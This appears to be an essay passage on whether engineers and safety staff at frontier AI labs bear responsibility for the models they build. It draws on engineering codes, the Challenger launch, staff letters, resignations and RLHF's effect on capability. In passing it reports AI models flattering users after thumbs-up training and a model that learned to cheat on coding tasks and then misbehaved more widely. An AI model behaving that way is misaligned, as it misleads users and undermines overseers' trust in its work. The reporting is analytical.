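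The rules for internal use are generally looser than the rules for release. At Google DeepMind, a model that could help somebody build a weapon needs protections against misuse before external deployment, but not before internal use or further development, presumably because Google's own staff are unlikely to misuse it that way. When the risk is that the model itself may misbehave, Google also requires protections for "high-risk" internal use. If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against its misbehavior before large-scale internal use. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published to meet new legal requirements, OpenAI approves internal use and continued development once the remaining risk is acceptable.

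Outsiders may learn late that a company is using a model internally. Anthropic publishes a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. If staff started using such a model on 1 March and the company reached that conclusion on 20 March, the analysis could appear as late as 19 April, after seven weeks of use.

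Ruth may well be one of the people using the model. If she lets last month's unreleased version rewrite the code for this month's training run, she has deployed a model herself. Leadership may have approved internal use in general, but she can't describe this deployment as somebody else's decision, because she chose the task and gave the model access to her files.

A company can't reverse a decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them can run, copy and retrain the model. OpenAI could replace the new GPT-4o with the old one because it ran the model on its own computers. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years so that staff could run more safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released it in August. Under its own framework, Google DeepMind normally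 protects a dangerous model's weights with strong security against theft, but it may waive this if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

An engineer at a company that always publishes its model weights can therefore leave the decision about deployment to fewer people. The leadership decides only once, before publication, and afterward nobody in particular decides how the model is used. If she knows the company will publish the weights regardless of the test results, her decision to finish the model may be the last one that could have gone the other way.

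Training also determines much of what a model will do, as the GPT-4o case shows. OpenAI traced the flattery partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which weakened another reward that had been keeping flattery in check. The staff building the model probably regarded the new reward as a technical improvement, but it altered how the model would treat hundreds of millions of people. The people who approved the release only failed to notice the effect. A reviewer can usually accept a model, reject it or ask for changes, but the builders have already chosen which model the reviewer will see.

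### When reviewers and staff have said no

Reviewers' findings do sometimes stop work at these companies, despite the examples of GPT-4o and the Pentagon contract. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that tests over the previous few days had left the company unable to rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Within days of the tests, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also began to monitor the model for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

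OpenAI had said it would halt the development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but in August it paused only the activities that fell short of its new rules. It has since released Astra models, which it rates as Critical in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) supports that rating, because both models, with their safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The review changed how OpenAI handled the model and what protections the model had, which may have prevented serious harm, but it did not keep the model from the public.

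Anthropic has held a model back for longer. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude publicly only when the gap between Claude and other companies' public models had narrowed. Anthropic's leadership also refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026 at considerable cost to the business, and Turner, who is scathing about his own employer, gives Anthropic credit for this. The people who decide can evidently resist heavy pressure, though Ruth can't count on them to do so.

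Staff have changed decisions as well. Google dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested. Turner also reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract in 2026, apparently because of an ethics review, and concedes that the review affects decisions at least sometimes. His own campaign failed, but the New York Times reported that Google researchers' signatures on the brief supporting Anthropic had added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on Google. Turner had recruited eight of the 18 signatories from Google DeepMind.

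We can't tell from these examples how often reviewers stop what they should. Companies choose which pauses to announce, and they have a reason to announce the ones that make them look careful. The public record may also leave out many successes, because when a tester persuades a manager to drop a bad idea, companies don't usually announce it. Ruth can find out more easily than an outsider by asking colleagues which projects the reviewers have changed and whether the leadership accepted their advice when it was expensive to follow.

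### Evaluators inside the labs

In late 2026 two of the companies let outsiders in to check. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI described its arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

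These evaluators improve on the earlier procedures mainly by better meeting the second and fourth conditions. They can see much of what the staff see, and they don't lose a bonus if the launch is delayed. They could also ask Ruth what went wrong during a training run, which someone who reads only the final report might never learn. If she answers candidly, she can reasonably expect her worry to reach someone with no stake in the release.

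These evaluators don't meet the third condition, because none of them can stop a model. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank examiner's regulator can order the bank to change what it is doing. METR can publish a critical report and hope that the leadership, the public or the government acts on it. That may be a strong sanction for a company that cares about its reputation, but it is weaker if the report appears after the model has been running inside the company for weeks, which OpenAI's right to request delays makes more likely. The companies also invited these evaluators in and can presumably ask them to leave, so evaluators who value their access have some reason to be tactful. Ruth can cite them as grounds for believing what her company says about the danger, but the chief executive still decides whether to deploy.

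## What engineering's own rules ask of the person who builds

The last premise of the builder's claim is that Ruth's profession allows her to be indifferent to how her work is used. If she is an engineer, she can check this premise against her profession's written rules, which her employer cannot cancel.

### What the codes require

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers of all kinds in the United States. Its *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to serve each employer or client as "faithful agents or trustees". Since public safety is paramount, it comes before loyalty to an employer or client.

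The more detailed rules require an engineer to notify her employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules her judgement "under circumstances that endanger life or property". If her employer insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards, she must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. She must accept personal responsibility for her professional work, and she may not use a company as a "cloak" for unethical acts. According to a closing note, real people perform engineering services and set companies' policies, so working through a company doesn't change what each of them owes.

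NSPE lets engineers divide up their work, so one engineer may coordinate a whole project as long as qualified engineers sign the parts they prepared. A good bridge is still good engineering if robbers escape across it. An engineer may often have to accept somebody else's decision, but she may not keep quiet about a danger to life. Engineers have a stricter rule here than lawyers. Under the American Bar Association's model rule, a lawyer "may" speak up to prevent a death, but under NSPE's, an overruled engineer "shall" notify somebody.

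Two other societies are closer to Ruth's kind of work. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also makes public safety paramount, and its members promise to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, warns in its 2018 code that well-meant actions can do harm, "including those that accomplish assigned duties". The code requires members to report signs of risk and says they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing, but it also warns that careless reports can do harm. The ACM also asks for extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, people must reassess them often while the system is in use, or not deploy it.

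The National Society of Professional Engineers compared the codes of engineering societies and found that most treat public safety as the most fundamental obligation, and all but a handful address disclosing concerns to authorities. An engineer who follows such a code therefore can't say that danger to the public is outside her job.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The best-known test of these duties took place on 27 January 1986. Engineers in Utah at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature in Florida would be well below freezing before the next morning's launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster, and rubber stiffens in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The coldest launch so far, at 53°F, had let the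 most soot past a seal.

That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later heard testimony about what followed. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that the limit might delay the launch until April.

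Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint. Both stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend launching. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the call. NASA's managers told him it was not his concern. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff and killed all seven people on board.

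Lund had the same evidence after he changed hats, but he was answering a different question. Normally Thiokol had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly. That night, he testified, he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer".

Lund's switch from engineer to manager also removed a safeguard. Hardy had said he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection, so Lund could probably have stopped the launch by repeating his advice. Linda Keen, the Canadian nuclear regulator, kept judging her reactor by its safety, so Parliament had to overrule her in public. If Lund had done the same, NASA would have had to overrule its contractor's engineers openly to launch. Instead, he made the trade-off that was NASA's to make, and NASA received a recommendation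 to launch that looked like an engineering judgement.

Ruth would most like to share Boisjoly's position. He told the commission that he would never deny management the right to hear an engineer and then decide, and that once he had spoken there was no point in doing more. He had done much more than Ruth, who tells only her friend that she is worried. But the launch director and three other senior officials testified that they hadn't known of his objection, and the launch director said that he would not have launched if he had. NASA's managers had treated the question as one to settle at their own level. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, knew of a concern but didn't report it to the officials above him, partly because that was "not the reporting channel".

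An engineer can hand over a decision properly, yet the people who make it may not know what she said. Under NSPE's rule, an overruled engineer might have told NASA, Thiokol's client, that the engineers still disagreed. That option is clearer in hindsight. At the time, Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify the danger, and a launch at 75°F had also let soot past a seal. He had also accepted earlier flights with imperfect seals.

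The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers and engineers had both gradually come to treat damage to the seals as normal, and that the managers broke no rules that night. Her account contradicts the usual story of reckless managers and wise engineers. If she is right, the case is even less comforting for Ruth, because people can follow a careful procedure at every step and still approve an unsafe launch.

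Thiokol's engineers wanted to stay within the range of temperatures they had experience with. A frontier lab can't follow that rule literally, because it trains each new model partly to find out what a larger or differently trained one can do. When engineers build something new, they first test it where a failure would do little damage. Ruth could similarly ask to train the model in stages and test it after each one, without claiming the right to decide on the launch.

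### Whether machine learning is a profession

Ruth might reply that none of these codes applies to her, since she has no licence, no client and perhaps no ACM membership. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist of technology at Oxford, gave the fullest version of this argument in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He compared AI development with medicine and found that it lacked common aims and duties to the people it serves, a long professional history with settled norms, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and robust legal and professional accountability. Aims are less likely to be shared in AI development because a developer's company may want something that the public doesn't, while a doctor and her patient both want the patient to get better.

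Evidence suggests that the codes have little influence. Andrew McNamara and colleagues (2018) gave ethical problems to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and found that telling them to consider the ACM's code made no observable difference to their answers. Americans could once take a licensing exam in software engineering, but only 81 people sat it in five rounds, and the examiners dropped it in 2019. Mittelstadt is probably right that machine learning is not yet a profession in the way medicine is, but it differs less from other kinds of engineering. Many engineers in American industry also work without a licence, because state laws often exempt them.

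But it doesn't follow that Ruth may ignore how her work is used. A code can add duties and sometimes grant permissions. The lawyers who stayed silent while Alton Logan was in prison could at least cite their profession's rules. An engineer without a code has no such rules to cite, and still has the duties everyone has, including the duty not to endanger people recklessly.

The objection therefore hurts Ruth more than it helps her. If machine learning is a branch of engineering, engineering's rules forbid her to be indifferent to public safety. If it isn't a profession, she escapes some special duties, such as NSPE's duty to withdraw, but she has no professional rules that could permit what would otherwise be wrong. Her company would have to give that permission, and it has trouble showing that it has the standing to do so.

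Ruth does lose the support of colleagues by not having a profession. The philosopher Michael Davis discussed Lund's decision in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991). He treats a code as a convention among people in the same occupation, who can all do better work if each can count on the others to keep it. An employer who wants an unsafe design has less power over an engineer if every other engineer would refuse it too. Lund had benefited from this convention, so on Davis's view he owed it to his colleagues to keep his engineering hat on. If Ruth refuses an unsafe training run, she can't count on the next engineer to do the same. Her refusal is therefore less effective, though the run is still just as unsafe.

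### What accepting a job commits a person to

Some of Ruth's duties come from her decision to take the job. Michael Hardimon's *Role Obligations* (1994) is the standard modern account of such duties. He defines them as moral requirements that attach to an institutional role, get their content from the role's purpose, and bind because of the role itself. Someone who takes a job accepts all the duties that come with it, including those the contract doesn't list. A lifeguard whose contract mentions only the pool's hours must still rescue a drowning swimmer. Hardimon thinks that even unchosen roles, such as being a daughter or a citizen, can bind people who would accept them on reflection.

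A. John Simmons replies in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996) that a role cannot bind anyone by itself. An institution can attach duties to a position whether or not those duties are good, so their moral force has to come from outside the role, for instance from a promise or from fairness. If a club elects someone treasurer without asking him, he has no moral duty to keep its books, even if its constitution clearly assigns that task to the treasurer.

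Hardimon and Simmons disagree mainly about roles that people don't choose. Ruth chose hers, so both would say that she owes her company something, but neither view lets her job excuse otherwise wrongful work. If Hardimon is right, what her role requires depends on its purpose, not just on her list of tasks, and a lab that says it exists to make AI go well for humanity can hardly want engineers who ignore whether it does. If Simmons is right, her promise binds her to the company, but it can't cancel what she owes to people who didn't take part in it.

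When she takes a job, she needs a reason to join that company at all, and she can't explain her presence by citing orders, since nobody conscripted her. While she does the job, her colleagues are entitled to careful work, and she should usually accept reasonable decisions that she dislikes. Judging by the engineering codes, objecting to a danger is part of the job, so it doesn't betray the employer. Her promise doesn't commit her to stay. Leaving ends her obligation to do the work, but not every duty that came with it. If she alone knows that the alarms on a training run are faulty, she should tell somebody before she leaves.

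### Signing a letter and staying

Lab staff have recently objected in several ways. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter earlier in 2026 asking their employers to resist looser limits on military AI. The statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, addressed AI as a whole. Its signatories warned that AI capable of doing AI research might improve faster than people can understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" such development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 signatures by the following day and quoted an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff figures, that about 4 percent of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams had signed.

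Many signatories have jobs like Ruth's. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, includes OpenAI's technical lead for pretraining data. David Clyde, who also works on pretraining there, commented that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. People who sign such a statement can't also claim that the danger is for others to think about. But 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, so many apparently thought it unwise to object under their own names.

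The letter does not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, cites the fear of losing ground to less cautious rivals, which explains why the staff wrote to a government. Their request is the kind of notice to an outside authority that engineering codes provide for, but it doesn't show that they may keep working as before while they wait for an answer. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter far too mild. He says, as quoted by thezvi, that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would destroy civilisation, the authorities would close it immediately.

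Soares's comparison raises the question of who has to prove what, which also caught Lund out. Bridge engineers must show that a bridge will stand, and they have tested standards for doing so. Nobody has comparable standards for a frontier model, so demanding proof of safety might stop the work altogether. Only some signatories would welcome that. Even so, an engineer can't fairly treat a model as if it had passed a standard when none exists.

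Signing by itself does little to change what someone builds the next day. Whether it is enough depends on what else the person could do, and lab staff may have more influence than most employees. A venture capitalist argues in Brookings' *Researchers United* that people who can extend the frontier are so scarce that losing them could be fatal to a lab. *Researchers United* also concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that others replace those who leave. Organised staff can ask for more than one worried engineer can.

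### Bargaining for the right to refuse

Staff at Google DeepMind in the UK are trying to change the terms of the job. *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (Carroll, 2026) reported that workers voted in April to unionise, partly to resist deals with the US and Israeli militaries. On 5 May they asked the company to recognise two unions. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage, and the vote was not a ballot of all staff. *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) reported the company's refusal on 20 May and its offer of mediated talks. The talks left staff dissatisfied, according to *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order a ballot. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

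Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December, with the ballot expected soon, that the organisers want the right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. This right would give employees an option between doing whatever the company assigns and resigning. But winning the ballot wouldn't secure it, because British law requires an employer that is forced to recognise a union to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The union would have to persuade Google to discuss anything else.

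A right to refuse work would also make it harder for the builder to appeal to her role. An engineer who may refuse to work on a targeting system without losing her job can't say that her role required her to build it. She would be more like a lawyer who is free to turn down a client, and people could fairly ask why she accepted.

### Leaving

Jacob Coxon had the same job as Ruth. In his post announcing his resignation on 8 September, which Mathrubhumi quotes, he described his work at OpenAI and Anthropic as "pretraining research". He had tried the milder course six weeks earlier by signing the July letter. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had given up his shares there, which would have vested two months later, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

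Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to. He objected to the enterprise, including the parts of it that were working as planned. Alex Turner, by contrast, left Google DeepMind over a particular decision, its Pentagon contract. Coxon's case matters because people often imagine that an employee must discover misconduct before she may conclude that her work is wrong.

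Coxon's resignation is weak evidence that the work was wrong, because colleagues with the same fears drew the opposite conclusion. Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but Hubinger stayed. His job is to make the models safer, which may give him a reason to stay that Coxon lacked. The resignation does show that a pretraining researcher can decide the question that the builder's claim leaves to others. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon also asked other researchers to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions", which they can do without resigning.

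### Legal protection for people who report danger

An engineer who reports a danger to people outside her company may lose her job or face a lawsuit, so what her profession can reasonably require of her depends partly on how well the law protects her. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

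Legislators have since closed some of the gap. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered reports that a company has broken the AI Act. British law has long gone further in one respect, because it can protect a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken a law. It covers DeepMind's staff in London, though the conditions are stricter for telling a newspaper than for telling an employer.

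California's SB 53 is the whistleblower law written most directly for frontier labs. It forbids these labs from punishing a covered employee who tells the authorities, or a suitable person inside the company, about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. A general fear of racing, like Coxon's, might not be specific enough to qualify.

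SB 53 covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator clearly qualifies, but a pretraining engineer may not. California protects other employees who report violations of the law, but a dangerous training run may not violate any. If Ruth and her company agree that dealing with danger is not part of her job, she may lose the protection she would need to report it. A lab that wanted its builders to speak up could include risk assessment in their job descriptions.

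## Whether a safety job excuses work that makes models more capable

Ingrid, an invented colleague of Ruth's, trains the company's models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. When Ruth's friend asks Ingrid whether she worries, she answers, "My job is to make the model less dangerous; others decide what to build and when to ship it." Engineering codes that put public safety first seem to support her answer. But a model that follows instructions well is also a better product, and the company can spend the revenue on training a more capable successor.

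Ingrid might defend this contribution by saying that safety is her purpose and the extra capability only a side effect, that her work does more good than harm, that someone less careful would otherwise have her job, or that she can influence the company from inside. People often conflate these arguments, though each depends on different facts.

### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of safety work that made models more capable. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of these choices, developers can train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method can teach qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as tact.

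Paul Christiano led much of OpenAI's early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because he saw it as a first step towards safer AI. The method also made models far more useful. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, published in 2022, human raters preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

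Two months later, Christiano (2023) defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder safety problems until they have tried the simple solution and seen how it fails. For example, few people will worry about a model that learns to fool its human raters if nobody has trained a model on human ratings. He thought the commercial effect was small, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and other people would increasingly have developed the method anyway. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, because the public would underestimate AI for longer and progress would then be more abrupt when people noticed.

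Christiano didn't claim that he had done no harm. He made a "wild" guess that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most between 2017 and 2020, but not the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

Critics thought Christiano's estimate was far too low. In the comments on his post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where it appeared, argued that human feedback was almost the only real difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't realised how good language models already were. He later accepted that the $10 billion figure might be right if total AI investment was as large as Habryka believed, and guessed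 that without ChatGPT's release, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later.

Another commenter objected that if others would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters. He is right, but the same applies to harm, so a safety researcher can't count all the benefits of her work and dismiss its harms on the grounds that somebody else would have caused them.

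Later evidence partly supports both sides of that exchange. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had raised a model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from about 16 to 71 percent by rewarding answers that a program could check. This gain needed no human ratings, which supports Christiano's view that human feedback was only a small part of AI progress. But DeepSeek still trained a language model by rewarding its answers, an approach that early work on human feedback had helped establish.

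Critics had also worried that human feedback would hide problems instead of solving them. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and it flattered users, which suggests that the critics were at least partly right. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Ordinary training from human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not on some longer tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic's Samuel Marks wrote that researchers still had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan reported. So a method that made chatbots much easier to sell has not yet led to a reliable way of making AI safe. Christiano never promised that it would, but his defence relied on its being progress towards one.

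### Measuring the overlap

Nolan also reported that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have claimed safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. If that were enough to settle the question, Ingrid would need no excuse, but neither would Ruth, since anyone who made a model more powerful would be doing safety work.

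*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to distrust this conclusion. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress, and the paper investigates which safety tests make this easy.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Each model's capability score was the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most, which captured about 71 percent of the variation. For each safety test, they then measured how closely the models' ranking on that test matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 percent means that the rankings were identical, 0 means that they had no consistent relation, and −100 percent means that one reversed the other. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent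 with one another.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It holds conversations of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
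| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

More capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge but also gave more flattering answers. A company could probably raise its TruthfulQA score just by having Ruth do her job, which is to train larger models. So a better score on a test with "truthful" or "ethics" in its name doesn't show that Ingrid's work is safety work. Ren and colleagues think intuition is a poor guide here, and recommend that people who design safety tests report how the scores correlate with capability.

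Their figures don't show that Ingrid's own methods make models more capable. Expensive cars tend to have both stronger engines and better brakes, but an engineer who improves the brakes hasn't made the engine stronger. To find out what Ingrid contributes, her company would have to compare two versions of the same model, one trained with her method and one without it. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The measure mostly tracks accuracy across different models, but it can still be useful for comparing methods on a single model. They also warn that a test isn't good just because its scores have a low correlation with capability.

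A safety property can also matter even if it improves with capability. One could reply to *Safetywashing* that people want a medical chatbot to avoid misconceptions, whatever makes it do so. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the improvement requires a safety team. The more useful response has been to design better tests. In 2025 Ren and several of the same co-authors published MASK, which separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so improving honesty takes work beyond scaling up.

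### Meaning well

Ingrid's appeal to her purpose resembles the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. On the usual version, a person may cause a harm she foresees if her act isn't wrong in itself, she intends only the good effect, the harm isn't her means of achieving it, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. Many versions add that she must have no less harmful way to achieve the good. In the standard example, a pilot who bombs a weapons factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die may be justified, but a pilot who kills the same number of civilians to frighten the rest is not.

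Ingrid seems to meet the conditions about intention and means. She doesn't want models to become more dangerous, and her work doesn't rely on that danger to succeed. A colleague who helped cause a small AI disaster, hoping to frighten legislators into action, would fail the condition about means because his plan would rely on the harm.

But Ruth doesn't want a catastrophe either. She wants a useful model, and the danger is a side effect of her work too. If a good purpose were enough, it would excuse both of them. Ingrid therefore has to meet the remaining conditions by showing that her work does enough good and that she couldn't do it less dangerously.

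Some philosophers doubt that purposes matter even this much. T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a person's intentions usually show something about her character and reasoning but seldom settle whether her act is permissible. Suppose two doctors give identical patients the same dose of morphine for severe pain, with the same small risk of death, and one of them secretly hopes his patient will die. His hope is horrible, but he may still give the dose because the patient needs it. By the same reasoning, Ingrid's good intentions reflect well on her but do not make her contribution permissible.

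### Doing more good than harm

Ingrid's second argument is that her work removes more danger than it adds. This is a form of offsetting, and whether it succeeds depends on how the harm and the benefit are related. The philosopher John Broome argues in *Climate Matters* (2012) that someone who emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and prevents another tonne from entering the air does no harm overall, because both actions affect the same atmosphere. But a surgeon who saves five patients on Monday may not kill someone on Tuesday, because the person he kills has a complaint however many others he has saved.

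Ingrid's work is like the carbon case only if it lowers the risk for the people it endangers. Suppose she makes it harder for amateurs to get a model's help with fraud, but her methods also speed up the development of a model that might escape human control. People who were never likely to be defrauded would bear the new danger and get little in return. But if she lowers the total chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, each person she endangers has some reason to welcome her work. This largely meets Applbaum's demand for a reason that every burdened person could accept.

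The danger also has to be lower than it would have been without Ingrid. Companies want chatbots that follow instructions, and will pay for that whether or not anyone calls it safety. If the product team would have asked for her latest project anyway, she should probably assume it adds little to safety.

The main difficulty is estimating how much the work improves safety and how much it speeds up capabilities. Christiano and Habryka both knew the field well but disagreed about whether the speed-up was negligible. A person whose salary depends on the answer is likely to err in her own favour.

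### A worse person in the post

The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is no stronger when safety staff make it. But Ingrid can make a more specific version, because caring about safety is part of doing her job well. A replacement who cared less might run the same tests and overlook the results.

This argument succeeds only if the likely replacement would be worse, the job allows Ingrid to use her own judgement, and she does use it. If she approves everything to keep the job, she can't claim to be keeping out somebody who would approve anything.

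The first of these conditions, that taking the job keeps out someone worse, may fail at exactly the companies where worried people most want to work. If ten equally worried researchers apply for a post and one turns it down, another of the ten will take it. Critics have complained that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and Carlsmith, who joined the company in November 2025, accepted in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that this was a real concern. A worried person who takes a safety post at a less careful company can more plausibly claim to keep out someone worse, though she may find it harder to get anyone there to listen.

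### Influence from inside

Safety staff usually rely most on the argument that their job lets them influence the company. For this argument to work, an employee needs access to the people who make the decisions, enough independence to disagree with them, and some sign that disagreement changes what they do. She also needs a point at which she would leave. Otherwise the argument would justify staying whatever the company did, since there will always be another decision to influence.

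Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, argues that working there does more harm than good. He objected to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that help solve large problems, including OpenAI and Anthropic jobs in its handpicked listings. In other industries, he says, making a machine safe starts with narrowing what it is for, who will use it and where. Labs want to sell one system to everybody for everything, so their safety staff make small repairs that can't keep up with the growth in capability. Their presence also makes the company look responsible, he says, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and resist stricter rules. Ellen would prefer that labs leave such "close-to-ceremonial" posts unfilled.

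One critic of Ellen answered that even a researcher with little power can learn what a lab is doing and report serious recklessness that outsiders may never discover. Engineers may also take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who is worried. Ellen replied that this would reassure him if employees were actually speaking out. His point is a fair test for an individual employee, who can ask herself what she has reported and what came of it.

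80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs Ellen had complained about because the advertisement had come to look more like capabilities work, but it kept most of the others. It advises applicants to judge each role separately. It thinks jobs at leading AI companies could be very valuable, but warns that some could do serious harm and is especially wary of those that mainly advance capabilities. Judging each role seems more sensible than judging a whole company, though it requires applicants to predict effects that even insiders dispute.

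Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its model Claude should think and behave, and he gave unusually full reasons for the move. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the kind of technology Anthropic is building will destroy humanity's future, and that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". He also supports a global, enforceable halt to developing superintelligence until people understand much better how to build it safely.

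Carlsmith nevertheless expects Anthropic to do more good than harm. A frontier lab can study the most capable models, show the public how they misbehave, set an example for its competitors and support regulation. He is wary of relying on any of this where it would badly hurt the company's business. He also thinks a person could rightly work at a company that does more harm than good. He would expect most work at such a company to be harmful, because staff normally strengthen whatever their company is doing, but one person's work may be an exception.

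Carlsmith recognises that whether an act does good on balance is a different question from whether it is permissible, and he doesn't try to settle whether the first implies the second. He has a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Evan Hubinger, are right to work on safety at AI companies. But an intuition about admired colleagues is weak evidence, because whether they are acting rightly is what is in dispute.

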